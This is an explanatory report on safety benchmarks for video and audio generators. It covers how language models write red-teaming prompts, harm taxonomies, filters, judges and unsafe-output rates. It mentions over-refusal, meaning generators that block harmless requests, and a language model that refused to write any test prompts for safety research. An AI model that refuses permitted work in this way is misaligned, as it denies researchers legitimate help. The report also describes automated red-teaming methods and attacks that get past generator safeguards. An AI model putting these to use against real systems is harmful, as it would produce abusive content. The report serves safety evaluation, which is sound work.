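# Automatically generated red-teaming prompts for safety benchmarks of text-to-video and text-to-audio models

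## What is a safety benchmark for video and audio generators, and why are its prompts written by machine?

A text-to-video model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a short video clip, and a text-to-audio model turns one into an audio clip. A safety benchmark for such models is a fixed list of prompts meant to elicit harmful output, plus a rule for deciding whether a clip is harmful. Researchers run the list through a generator and report how often the output is harmful. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write or rewrite most of these prompts.

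### The models under test

Video generators change quickly. In 2024, commercial models made silent clips of three or four seconds. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) gives 15 to 30 seconds as the standard length and describes built-in sound as a baseline expectation. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a model with synchronized dialogue and sound effects, but the company withdrew the model in April 2026.

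Text-to-audio models come in three kinds. Sound-effect models produce noises and scenes, such as a dog barking behind a door. *TTA-Bench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares ten of these, including Meta's AudioGen and Stability AI's Stable Audio Open. Speech models read a given text aloud. Music models make a song from a description of its style, often with lyrics. The difference matters for safety testing because a speech model is given the harmful words, while a sound-effect model has to create the harmful noise itself.

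A video or audio generator may have an input filter, an output filter, or both. An input filter screens the prompt before generation, usually by blocking listed words or prompts close to them in meaning. An output filter screens the finished clip. Of the four video models that Miao, Zhu and colleagues tested in *T2VSafetyBench* (2024), Pika had an input filter, Gen2 an output filter, Stable Video Diffusion both and Open-Sora neither. Developers can also train the model to avoid certain content. Outsiders can only infer this from the results, as when Pika accepted prompts asking for brand logos but returned videos without them. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) reports that conventional speech models read harmful text aloud with no safeguard, while newer ones built on language models refuse much of it.

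This report covers only models that generate video or audio. Models that take video or audio as input and answer in text have their own benchmarks, some with confusingly similar names. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) pairs 2,264 questions with synthetic videos and checks whether the written answers are harmful. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compares a model's replies to the same request when spoken and when typed. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of model, with 780 safety prompts for video generators and 990 video-and-question pairs for models that take video as input.

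### One harm category from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know how readily a video generator will make fake news footage. The team starts from a harm taxonomy, which lists and defines the categories of harm the benchmark is meant to cover. The category here is misinformation, which *T2VSafetyBench* defines to include fabricated news. The team gives the definition to a prompt-writing model and asks for sixty scenes. One of them shows a television reporter in waders outside a flooded town hall, under a breaking-news banner that names a real town where no flood has happened.

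Someone then screens the list and removes ten prompts, leaving fifty. Three of the ten describe real floods, two ask for a cartoon flood that nobody would mistake for news, and five repeat the prompt about a reporter in waders with a different town. The team submits each remaining prompt to the tested model four times. The input filter blocks five prompts, so the model makes 180 clips instead of 200.

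A judge, who may be a person or a model that can read images, scores each clip between 0 and 1 against the definition. A clip with a legible banner and a plausible street gets 0.9. Another clip, which shows sloshing brown water with no reporter or banner, gets 0.1 because nobody could pass it off as news. Suppose 54 clips score above 0.5.

The result is the unsafe-output rate. For $N$ prompts and $K$ outputs per prompt, with $s_{ij}$ the judge's score for output $j$ of prompt $i$ and $\tau$ the cut-off,

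$$U = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[s_{ij} > \tau]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and a blocked output scores 0. In the flood example $U = 54/200$, or 27 percent. Miao and colleagues used these same settings, four videos per prompt and a cut-off of 0.5, and called the result the NSFW ("not safe for work") rate. Others call it the toxic rate, the harmful content generation rate or the attack success rate. A stricter variant counts a prompt as failed if any one of its outputs is harmful, which can only give an equal or higher figure.

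The rate depends on the denominator. Dividing by all 200 requested clips measures the whole product, including its filter. Dividing by only the 180 clips that exist would give 30 percent, which is the rate for prompts that get past the filter.

Potter and colleagues distinguish these by reporting two numbers, the share of prompts that a model fails to refuse and the share that result in harmful video. Amazon's Nova Reel accepted 37 percent of the prompts and produced harmful video for 10 percent. If both figures are shares of all prompts, about 27 percent of the prompts it accepted produced harmful video. That is within the range of the four open models in the same test (24 to 36 percent), which refuse nothing. This calculation is rough, because the prompts that pass a filter are probably milder than the ones it blocks, but it suggests that Nova Reel's good score comes mostly from refusing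 prompts.

### What differs from testing a chatbot

A safety test prompt for a video or audio generator has to describe a scene or a sound, because a video or sound effect can do harm only through what people see or hear. Asking how to spread a rumour about a flood would be a good test for a chatbot, which can do harm by explaining something, but the question doesn't specify a scene for a video model to show.

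A model may also score low on harm simply because it can't make what the prompt describes, and missing this is the main way to misread the scores. The four open models in *VMDT* accepted every prompt, but the most direct requests produced harmful video only 34 to 46 percent of the time. The rate fell to between 14 and 26 percent when the prompts were less openly harmful, which Potter and colleagues attribute to limited ability, not better safety. Miao and colleagues found the same pattern for harm that appears only across a video's sequence of frames. Their GPT-4 judge marked 81 percent of Pika's clips unsafe but at most about 10 percent of the clips from the other three models, which could not reliably animate such sequences.

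Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *SafeGen-Bench* that assessing safety becomes irrelevant when a model cannot follow the prompt, and they report a quality score beside each safety score. In their results, CogVideoX had the worst average for safety and the best for quality, while Runway's Gen-3 Turbo had the best for safety and the worst for quality. Gen-3 Turbo also blocks some inputs, so capability alone doesn't explain the pattern. Still, a low rate of unsafe output is hard to interpret without a quality score, and rates from the weak models of 2024 are probably a poor guide to the safety of a generator from late 2026.

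The same prompt can also produce a different clip each time, because many of these models generate clips from random noise. Benchmarks therefore request several clips per prompt. Chatbot replies vary too, but generating another one takes very little compute.

Generating test outputs costs far more for video than for text or speech. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced 15-second clips from Google's current video model at a 30 percent lower price. According to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026), that price is $0.07 per second at 720p, or $1.05 for a full-length clip. *T2VSafetyBench* has 4,400 prompts, so generating four such clips for each would produce 17,600 clips and cost about $18,500 for one tested model. Google charges $3 per million tokens (word fragments) for output from its text model Gemini 3 Flash, so 17,600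 chatbot answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $26. The same number of 15-second recordings from Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS would cost about $60 at the rate that holds until the end of 2026.

Someone then has to watch those 17,600 clips, which run for 73 hours in total. Miao and colleagues had at least three volunteers view each of their (shorter) videos. With three viewers per clip, watching these would take 220 hours, not counting breaks.

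### Why machines write the prompts

Machine-written prompts don't lower that cost, and they may well raise it because they make it easy to add more prompts. They do save the labour of writing, and they provide prompts where too few exist.

Harmful prompts from real users are scarcest for new types of media, because they exist only where a service has been running for a while and someone has published its logs. Wang and colleagues found no existing data on toxic content in generated sound when they built their benchmark. Researchers can get around the shortage by converting other text into prompts, which a language model does quickly. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns ordinary news captions into unsafe image prompts. Real prompts also reflect what users happened to want, so some categories of a taxonomy are nearly empty, but a language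 model can write forty prompts for any category on request. It can also fit prompts to other material. For *SafeGen-Bench*, GPT-4 wrote each prompt to go with a particular starting image, and people then revised the text.

The older argument for writing prompts by machine is that it saves money. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual alternative, hiring annotators from diverse groups to write hostile prompts, as time-consuming and costly.

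A third reason is to spare people the distress of writing the prompts, since anyone who writes several hundred descriptions of cruelty has to imagine each one. Automation only partly solves this, because someone must still screen the prompts and often someone must watch the results. Miao and colleagues warned their volunteers about upsetting content, let them withdraw at any time and gave them ten minutes' rest after every twenty minutes of viewing.

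### From chatbot questions to sound prompts

The method comes from research on chatbots. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued that human annotation is expensive, which limits the number and variety of tests. They had one language model write questions, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher answer them, and a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) pick out the offensive answers. In the simplest version, they gave the question-writing model only the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it continued the list. This produced half a million questions, of which the chatbot answered 18,444 (3.7 percent) offensively.

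Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writing model to provoke more offensive answers, and the rate passed 40 percent. By then 78 percent of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the model kept repeating one line of questioning that worked. They also compared the machine's questions with a set written by paid human adversaries. About 36 percent of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 percent of those from the simplest machine method, so people and machines were finding different failures. The paper therefore recommends using the method alongside manual testing. A language model brings up some topics and groups of people more than others, and a flawed classifier will miss some of the harm.

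The jump from 3.7 to over 40 percent against the same chatbot also shows how a benchmark differs from open-ended red teaming. Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output. In an open-ended exercise, the testers, human or machine, follow up whatever works against one particular system and collect failures for its developers to fix. Any percentage they report depends on how hard they tried. A benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts for every model, so the rates can be compared. But testers can't add prompts to follow up a weakness they find, and developers can tune their filters to prompts they have already seen.

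In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) published I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), the first widely reused list of safety-test prompts for image generators. They collected existing prompts instead of using a model to write them. They chose seven concepts, from hate and violence to illegal activity, and described them with 26 keywords and phrases. For each one, they searched Lexica, a public archive of prompts and images from users of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and took the prompts behind the top 250 images. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts.

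Lexica matched the keyword against the picture rather than the text of the prompt, so only 1.5 percent of the prompts in I2P were toxic as text. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images from each prompt with Stable Diffusion, and automatic classifiers marked 39 percent of the images inappropriate, ranging from 34 to 52 percent across the seven concepts. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since they put the classifiers' false-positive rate at roughly 9 percent. A filter that looks for bad words in the prompt would have prevented very few of the inappropriate images.

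I2P depended on Lexica, a searchable archive of image prompts. The first video benchmark, *T2VSafetyBench* (2024), combined prompts from a published collection of user prompts with others written by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues had no such archive for sound effects when they made the first toxicity prompts for them in 2025, so they used a language model to help rewrite 150 of the I2P image prompts as sounds and composed 150 more.

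## Which harms do the prompts target, and which are left out?

Most teams adapt their harm taxonomies from documents that other people wrote for other purposes, such as company rules or film ratings. Those purposes largely explain which harms the taxonomies include.

### Where the categories come from

For T2VSafetyBench, Miao and colleagues read the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and surveyed dozens of people who work on AI safety. The benchmark's first version had 12 categories. The version published at the NeurIPS conference has 14 because it divides temporal risk (harm that appears only across a sequence of video frames) into three types.

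Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) found no earlier research on harm categories for generated video, so they drew the 12 categories in *SAFESORA* from the American film rating system and a framework that tells advertisers which content to keep their brands away from. One of the categories is "Debated Sensitive Social Issue". Advertisers have good reason to avoid such issues, but a video about one doesn't necessarily harm anybody.

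Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from the policies of four image platforms and three technology firms when they built *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark for image generators. These policies focus on content that offends users, exposes companies to legal liability or provokes public controversy. As expected of company policies, this focus roughly matches the concerns of a company's lawyers and press office.

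*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which tests generators that produce video and sound together, bases its five categories on the taxonomies of two earlier benchmarks, T2VSafetyBench and T2I-RiskyPrompt.

| Benchmark | Number of categories | Source of the categories | Logos or copyrighted characters | Misinformation | Real people's likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2VSafetyBench, Miao and colleagues | 14 in 4 groups (12 in the first version) | Policies of three AI companies, survey of practitioners | Yes | Yes | Public figures |
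| SafeSora, Dai and colleagues | 12 | Film ratings, advertising framework | No | No | No |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt, Zhang and colleagues | 14 in 6 groups | Policies of seven platforms and firms | Yes | No | Political figures |
| Multi2AV-Safety, Jiang and colleagues | 5 | Two earlier benchmarks | No | No | No |

All four lists cover violence, sexual content and crime. They differ over harms that can come from content that looks harmless, such as a video that uses someone else's face or a fake news report. *TEAR* (2025), an automated method for testing video generators, leaves these out too: its six categories are violence, gore, self-harm, pornography, illegal activity and disturbing content. Potter and colleagues have 13 categories for video generators, including one for physical harm to the viewer. It covers flashing or strobing video that can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy,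 whatever the video is about.

Benchmarks can also define the same category differently. Miao and colleagues count self-harm and animal cruelty as violence, while Ma and colleagues give each its own category. Zhang and colleagues classify any image with blood in it as violence, including medical images. They also classify any image of a political leader as politically sensitive, so a generator fails the test even if it produces an official portrait.

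In *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined how far such labels agree. They pooled eight sets of safety prompts for image generators, totalling 119,561 prompts, and had GPT-4o mini relabel them under a single taxonomy based on government regulations and company policies. The old and new labels agreed to some degree for sexual content, self-harm and hate. But GPT-4o mini relabelled most of the prompts originally labelled as discrimination as sexual content, and many of those labelled as criminal activity as economic harm. Some of these differences may be the model's errors. Even so, comparing two benchmarks' rates for "discrimination" probably means little without reading both definitions and some of the prompts.

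### From a category to a scene

Whoever writes the prompt has to decide who acts, what happens and where in order to turn a category such as trademark infringement into a scene. They also have to decide what a viewer must see or hear for the result to count as harmful, which is easy to overlook because it needn't appear in the prompt.

Miao and colleagues define trademark and copyright infringement as using protected material without authorization, "such as famous brand logos". They give this definition, with examples, to the GPT-4 model that writes the prompts, and give the definition again to the GPT-4 model that judges the videos. Nothing in a video shows whether the company authorized the use, so in practice the test is whether a famous logo is visible. The published examples are therefore tame. In one, friends in a park share a bucket of chicken from a well-known restaurant chain.

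A prompt could get closer to actual misuse by describing, for example, a market trader (who) sewing a fashion house's badge onto plain handbags (what) in a storeroom behind the stall (where). The clip would count as harmful only if it showed the trader adding a badge recognisable as that company's to an unbranded bag. If the badge were only a grey smudge, the clip would not count as harmful, however faithfully it showed the trader and the storeroom. For an audio generator, the equivalent of the badge might be a company's jingle in an advertisement that the company never made.

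Prompts like these contain little that a text filter would flag. Ma and colleagues point out that a request to show a famous logo looks innocuous but can still produce an infringing video.

Zhang and colleagues collected logo images from 200 large companies and had GPT-4 write 1,000 prompts from them. People then looked at the generated images and recorded what made each one risky, for instance a clear Toyota logo. InternVL2.5-4B, a small image-reading model, judged the logo images with 5.7 percent accuracy when it had only the definition of the category. Its accuracy rose to 97.6 percent when the instruction drew on this record to name the logo to look for. Checking for a named logo is a much easier task, but it is also the one the test requires.

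In the trademark category of T2VSafetyBench, GPT-4 marked 85.7 percent of the videos from the generator Kling as infringing, while human reviewers marked 38.1 percent. The published percentages for this category are all multiples of 1/21, so the tested subset seems to contain only 21 trademark prompts, and the two figures would correspond to 18 and 8 videos. Miao and colleagues don't explain the gap, but GPT-4 may have counted half-formed logos that people didn't recognise.

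Alibaba's *InGuard* (2026), which includes a benchmark for image generators called RevGen, avoids most of these arguments by counting only five named characters as violations, among them Snow White, SpongeBob and the cartoon cat Doraemon. Other copyrighted characters count as harmless, and so does a round blue robot animal that merely resembles Doraemon. This rule is easy to score, but it measures compliance with one company's policy rather than respect for copyright.

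### Categories that don't fit into a scene

Trademarks are a fairly easy case because a logo is visible. Misinformation is harder because whether a video is false depends on facts outside it. One T2VSafetyBench example describes a new fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. The cathedral did burn in 2019, so the same footage could be a fair reconstruction or fake news, depending on its caption. A prompt can also stop being false, for example if the town in the invented flood report later floods.

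Judging a video therefore requires knowing what it is presented as showing and whether that happened. Dai and colleagues address the first requirement by having people rate the prompt and the video together, because a video can be harmless alone but harmful in the context of its prompt. The second requires checking facts, and a judge model has no information about events after its training unless someone provides it.

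Miao and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as misinformation is hard, and they found no generator with specific measures against it. Human reviewers marked 37 to 90 percent of the videos in this category as unsafe, depending on the generator. These figures, too, probably depend largely on how many prompts the generators could illustrate convincingly.

People in different countries disagree about what counts as politically sensitive. T2VSafetyBench defines the category as content that "may be deemed sensitive or controversial", including derogatory depictions of politicians and sensitive historical events, but doesn't specify who decides. Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, had one of the lowest rates in this category, at 3.3 percent, compared with 51.7 percent for Stable Video Diffusion. Miao and colleagues attribute Kling's result to a filter that refuses requests containing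 politically sensitive keywords. The benchmark counts these refusals as safe, though a cartoonist who wanted to mock a head of government might consider them censorship.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the main industry benchmark for chatbots, has no category for political content. A working group open to anyone chose its 12 hazards by consensus. They include privacy and defamation, but the closest they come to politics is bad advice about elections.

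Human reviewers marked only 4 to 42 percent of the discrimination videos in T2VSafetyBench as unsafe. Miao and colleagues again attribute this to the generators' limited ability, since they could show clear, simple actions but rarely anything as abstract as unfair treatment.

Some discrimination only shows up across many clips. If a generator shows a man every time someone asks for a surgeon, an unsafe-output rate would miss the pattern because each video is harmless on its own. Potter and colleagues therefore test fairness separately from safety, using 1,086 prompts and measuring who appears in the results. Their score runs from −1 (the model avoids showing a group) to 1 (it favours the group), with 0 as the ideal. On prompts about social stereotypes, such as occupations, all seven video generators scored between −0.69 and −0.88 for older people, and all seven favoured white people.

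### Where the prompts pile up

A category can be on the list and still have few prompts. In the pool that Bavalatti and colleagues examined, about 49 percent of the prompts concerned sexual content, and no other harmful category exceeded 7.72 percent. Misinformation and discrimination were among the categories with low coverage. Most of this imbalance comes from a single set of about 56,000 captions for sexually explicit images, which makes up 47 percent of the pool. Removing that set would make the pool far more balanced, but there would still be just as few prompts about misinformation.

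Reusing old prompts carries such gaps into new benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues took their prompts for pornography, violence and disturbing content from existing datasets, which had plenty. They found few prompts about illegal activities, so they asked GPT-4o to list objects associated with each crime and combine them into scenes. Several subcategories of illegal activity still had fewer than 300 prompts, while the largest subcategories in the benchmark have more than 800.

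### Languages and cultures

Only 1.6 percent of the prompts in the pool were in a language other than English, and that may be an overestimate. The language detector identified Swahili more often than any other foreign language, ahead of French and Italian, and found no Chinese. It seems unlikely that so many prompts were written in Swahili, and the detector may have misread machine-altered text in some of the sets that isn't ordinary language.

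Most prompts are in English, and Chinese is the main exception. The prompts in *InGuard* come in both languages because the model that wrote them described each source image once in each. Language coverage isn't much better in chatbot testing. The first full version of AILuminate supports only American English and treats all regions alike. Ghosh and colleagues present this version as a first step and plan to add French, simplified Chinese and Hindi.

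An English prompt list is easy to translate, but the results could mislead. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, with generators built on multimodal language models. The diffusion models looked safe on non-English prompts only because they understood them poorly. The generators built on language models understood the prompts and produced unsafe images. A low rate of unsafe output for Hindi prompts is therefore reassuring only if the same generator can follow harmless prompts in Hindi.

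Translating the prompts also doesn't change the standards used to judge harm. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their harm labels vary with the culture and education of the people who assign them. They accept this because they use the labels mainly to help reviewers decide which of two videos is safer.

Miao and colleagues tried to reduce the variation by giving every reviewer the same definitions and examples, and by recruiting volunteers from different countries with a balanced gender ratio. These measures help with consistency, but the volunteers were mostly students, and the definitions draw on the policies of three American companies. The reviewers' judgments therefore still reflect those companies' standards, even though the reviewers came from different countries.

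Zhang and colleagues took similar steps and say their definitions combine domestic and international policies. They work in China, but all seven policies they list come from American or European organisations.

A taxonomy can also be too broad. If it counts educational or newsworthy material as harmful, a generator scores higher by blocking harmless requests (over-refusal). Miao and colleagues removed a small number of prompts from their own benchmark that would have led to too much censorship. Avoiding over-refusal is a design principle of the taxonomy in *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images.

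### How grave the harm is

Most benchmarks record which harm is present but not how serious it is. *InGuard* criticizes earlier image benchmarks for this, and its own prompts carry severity levels for pornography and gore. *InGuard* has no severity levels for copyright, and it doesn't cover misinformation or hate.

The judge's score measures how closely a video matches the category's definition, not how severe the harm is. In T2VSafetyBench, a score of 100 percent means a complete match and 60 percent means a partial one, so a legible logo on a chicken bucket can score higher than a blurry scene of serious violence. Some taxonomies include a crude severity scale by splitting a category in two, as Miao and colleagues do with explicit and borderline pornography, but both halves count equally.

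The overall rate in T2VSafetyBench is an unweighted average of 14 categories, so trademarks count as much as gore. Kling averaged 30.0 percent according to the GPT-4 judge, and the trademark category contributed about 6 of those points. It would have contributed under 3 with the human reviewers' figure for that category. The separate category rates are more useful than the average for readers who care more about some harms, such as gore, than about trademarks.

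### Music and private people

None of the four taxonomies in the table has a category for music. A song generator could set hateful lyrics to a cheerful tune or imitate a living singer, and a list designed for video has no obvious place for the imitation. Sound effects have their own list of five categories. Jiang and colleagues test generated sound as part of a video, but their categories (violence, sexual content, illegal activities, hate, and political sensitivity) leave out imitated voices.

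Realistic impersonation of private people is probably the more serious omission. T2VSafetyBench covers the likeness of public figures, and T2I-RiskyPrompt covers political leaders. Text prompts can test these cases because the generator's training data includes famous faces, so a name in the prompt can produce a likeness. The training data usually doesn't include the user's neighbour or former partner, so researchers would have to supply a photograph or voice recording of a real person and get that person's consent to use it.

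Two benchmarks address privacy, but neither focuses on impersonation. *VPA-Guard* (2026) introduces VVA-Bench, which tests generators that animate a supplied image. One of its seven categories is violation of privacy and rights, with examples such as following a person, exposing documents or simulating a recording made without consent. These are mostly intrusions rather than impersonation. Potter and colleagues give video generators 1,000 captions from a common training dataset to see whether they reproduce the original videos. They found little memorization, which is reassuring about leaked training data, but the test does not cover fake videos of a neighbour.

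The benchmark by Jiang and colleagues already accepts photographs and recordings as input, so it could include impersonation. But it was designed to cover all 11 ways of combining text, images, audio and video, which takes a lot of work. Its 11,024 requests are split about equally among five categories, so a sixth category of the same size would add roughly 2,200 requests. Three experts labelled 32,592 outputs for the existing five.

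## How does a language model write test prompts from a few examples?

Writing 2,200 requests for one new category by hand would take weeks. With few-shot prompting, a team supplies a handful of examples, called seed prompts, and a language model continues the list. The model picks up more than the topic from these examples, so the generated prompts depend on who wrote the examples and which model continues the list.

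### The basic procedure

A language model predicts how a text continues. Perez and colleagues used a numbered list that had a heading but no entries. If the list already has eight entries, the model will probably write a ninth that resembles them in subject, length and style.

Miao and colleagues took their procedure for generating test prompts on a large scale from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). The procedure was originally meant for teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions, not for safety testing, and had GPT-3 write its own practice tasks.

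Wang and colleagues began with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. For each request to GPT-3, they drew eight tasks from the pool, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had produced earlier, and put them in a numbered list. GPT-3 continued the list from number 9 and stopped before number 16, so one request could add at most seven tasks. A new task joined the pool only if its word overlap with every task already there was below 0.7, and it could then serve as an example in later requests. This produced 52,445 tasks for about $600.

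The two model-written examples are included to add variety, and the six human-written ones probably keep the list from drifting towards GPT-3's typical output. The examples in each group are chosen at random, whereas FLIRT, a method for testing image generators, swaps in examples that have already produced harmful output.

To adapt this procedure for a safety benchmark, a team states the harm category and its definition in the instruction above the examples, and a person reads every surviving prompt before it joins the pool. Wang and colleagues did not have a person review instructions before adding them to the pool, but they checked a sample of 200 afterwards and found that 92 percent described a valid task. That standard is easier to meet than fitting the definition of a harm category such as misinformation.

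The team also has to remove Self-Instruct's filter, which discards any task containing words such as "image" or "picture" because GPT-3 could only handle text. *SeRL* (2025), a more recent method for training language models, keeps the 0.7 threshold and uses a longer list of forbidden words that includes "map". A benchmark that used this list would discard any prompt for a fake weather forecast that mentions a map.

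### What counts as a near-copy

The overlap measure is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that series has $\ell$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual form of the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Suppose the pool contains the 11-word prompt "A television reporter in waders stands outside a flooded town hall", and the model offers three new ones:

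| New prompt | Words | Shared series | Score | Result at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A television reporter in waders stands outside a flooded railway station | 11 | 9 | 0.82 | Rejected |
| Wearing waders, a TV journalist reports from the steps of a flooded town hall | 14 | 5 | 0.40 | Kept |
| A newsreader at a studio desk announces the closure of every bank in the country | 15 | 2 | 0.15 | Kept |

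The second prompt describes the same scene as the original but passes easily because its wording is different. The threshold usually catches prompts with a word or two swapped but often misses paraphrases, so a person still has to look for those.

### One round with numbers

Suppose the team has 30 seed prompts for fake news footage. It sends the model the definition of misinformation and eight of the seeds, and asks for seven more prompts. It does this ten times, redrawing the eight seeds each time, which gives 70 candidates.

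*SeDi-Instruct* (2025), a variant of the method for chatbot training data, reports that a threshold of 0.7 discards about half of what the model writes, while a looser one of 0.85 discards about a fifth. At those rates, the stricter threshold would keep about 35 of the 70 candidates and the looser one about 56, and the team chooses 0.7.

A reviewer reads the 35 prompts and removes 13, including six that retell an existing scene in new words, like the journalist on the town hall steps. The remaining 22 join the pool, which now holds 52.

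The second round will probably yield fewer new prompts, because each candidate now has to differ from 52 prompts instead of 30. It can also magnify whatever the reviewer let through. If nine of the 22 new prompts are about floods, floods will often appear in the examples and the model will write more prompts about them.

### How Miao and colleagues built T2VSafetyBench

Just over half of the 4,400 prompts in the first version of T2VSafetyBench come from VidProM, a collection of 1.67 million prompts that people gave to video generators on the chat platform Discord. Because that was too many to read, Miao and colleagues narrowed them down using scores from Detoxify, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. They reviewed by hand only the prompts that scored above 0.8 and kept 2,325.

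The review was necessary because Detoxify was trained on online comments, not on descriptions of scenes. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025), which compares filters for image generators, found Detoxify poor at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of prompts for image generators, reports a test of a multilingual detector from Detoxify's developers on 2,000 hand-labelled prompts. The detector flagged 96 percent of the unsafe prompts, but only 36 percent of the prompts it flagged were unsafe.

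Reviewing the flagged prompts removes false alarms but can't recover harmful prompts that scored below the cut-off. The cut-off probably excludes nearly all requests for fake news or famous logos, since their wording is harmless. The VidProM prompts are therefore likely to be the ones with openly harmful wording, which are the easiest for an input filter to block.

GPT-4 wrote another 1,230 prompts. Its instruction included the red-teaming purpose, the 12 categories, a definition and examples for one category, and a request for "diverse, non-repetitive test cases varying in length and complexity". GPT-4 still repeated itself. Miao and colleagues attribute this to a self-reinforcing effect, in which a sentence already in the text makes similar sentences more likely. Few-shot prompting depends on the same tendency, since each prompt the model writes acts as an example for the next.

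The problem should therefore be worst in long lists. *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024), which adapts Self-Instruct to Japanese, describes prompting GPT-4 with three example tasks to generate seventeen more. When GPT-4 writes the last task, it has already written 16 of the 19 tasks before it.

Miao and colleagues first deleted prompts that meant the same as existing ones, but found that this didn't make the set varied enough. They then used Self-Instruct, with a seed pool that combined prompts from VidProM with GPT-4's earlier prompts. This gives each request a different set of examples, some of them written by real users. Finally, they edited the results to fit the category definitions. They don't report how much more varied the prompts became.

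The remaining 845 prompts come from published methods for getting harmful requests past a generator's safeguards. Miao and colleagues share these prompts only on request.

The version published at NeurIPS has different counts:

| Source of the prompts | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| VidProM | 2,325 | 1,787 |
| I2P | 0 | 87 |
| Gate2AI, a site where people share prompts | 0 | 302 |
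| Written by the researchers from unsafe images | 0 | 665 |
| GPT-4 | 1,230 | 1,558 |
| Published attacks | 845 | 752 |
| Total | 4,400 | 5,151 |

The number of VidProM prompts fell by 538 while the benchmark grew, perhaps because of stricter screening. A result for "T2VSafetyBench" is therefore ambiguous without the version. The results in the NeurIPS version also come from a subset of 689 prompts.

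Miao and colleagues describe the first four sources in the table, which make up 55 percent of the NeurIPS version, as real-world data. That description is generous, because they wrote 665 of these prompts themselves after looking at pictures from a collection of unsafe images. Without those, the share from users is 42 percent. Some of these users were writing for image generators. That is true of the I2P prompts and probably of the Gate2AI prompts, since the page cited for them collects prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Only the 35 percent from VidProM were clearly written by users for video.

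### Seeds from users and seeds from researchers

SafeSora, which Dai and colleagues built mainly to help train safer video generators, has a similar mix. Of its 14,711 prompts, 6,552 (44.54 percent) come from users. Dai and colleagues collected 5,203 of these from four Discord channels over a year and took 1,349 harmful ones from VidProM. To even out the categories, they produced the other 8,159 by rewriting image-generator prompts or writing new ones on chosen themes.

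User prompts show what people ask for and how they phrase it, but many are too vague to make good tests. Dai and colleagues give the example of a request for a war video that mentions no place, people or action. A language model given such prompts as examples will probably write vague ones too. With a vague prompt, the generator determines whether anything harmful appears.

Dai and colleagues had language models expand some of the prompts to get better videos, and 42 percent of the videos in SafeSora come from expanded versions. In one published example, a 17-word request for a tour of a magical workshop grew to about 165 words, with camera angles and a soundtrack. Expansion can also change what the prompt tests. In another example, the longer version replaced blood with a red liquid resembling cranberry juice. If the resulting video looked harmless, that would be because of the language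 model's substitution, not the video generator.

Researchers can write complete scenes for any category. About 7,150 of SafeSora's prompts could lead to a harmful video. Only 1,349 of these come from VidProM. Researchers probably wrote most of the others, since ordinary users mostly ask for harmless things. But these prompts show how researchers imagine misuse, which may differ from real misuse. Somebody who wants to pass off a fake flood as news might ask for shaky phone footage of a street, without a reporter or banner.

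Combining both kinds of seed, as Miao and colleagues did, makes sense, but a random draw from the mixed pool may include only one kind. If 10 of 100 seeds come from users and the team draws eight at random, there is a 42 percent chance that none of the eight comes from a user. Self-Instruct avoids this problem for its own two groups by always drawing six examples from one and two from the other.

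### Doing without seeds

Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoRed*, a study of chat models, that prompts written from seed examples stay too close to those examples in meaning. They instead give the prompt-writing model a description of a person, such as an engineer who maintains satellites or a dog owner who wants to avoid antibiotics, and ask for a question from that person's point of view.

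To sort the results, the researchers tried an initial batch of prompts on six small chat models and counted how many gave a harmful answer. They then trained a classifier to predict this count from the prompt alone. Out of 100,000 prompts written with personal descriptions, 373 had a predicted count of five or six. Out of 100,000 written without them, 26 did, and the prompts were often simple and blunt.

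This is good evidence that a model needs something concrete to start from, but weaker evidence against using seeds. The seed-based methods that Diao and colleagues compare with theirs mostly disguise or rewrite existing requests. The comparison doesn't include Self-Instruct, which rejects new prompts that are too similar to old ones.

### Which model writes the prompts

Many language models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and a request for harmful test prompts can look like one. Diao and colleagues compared three prompt-writing models in runs of about 50,000 prompts each, again counting a prompt as usable if its predicted count was at least five. Mistral-Large produced 1,944 usable prompts, the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 4,512, and Llama3-8B-Instruct produced none.

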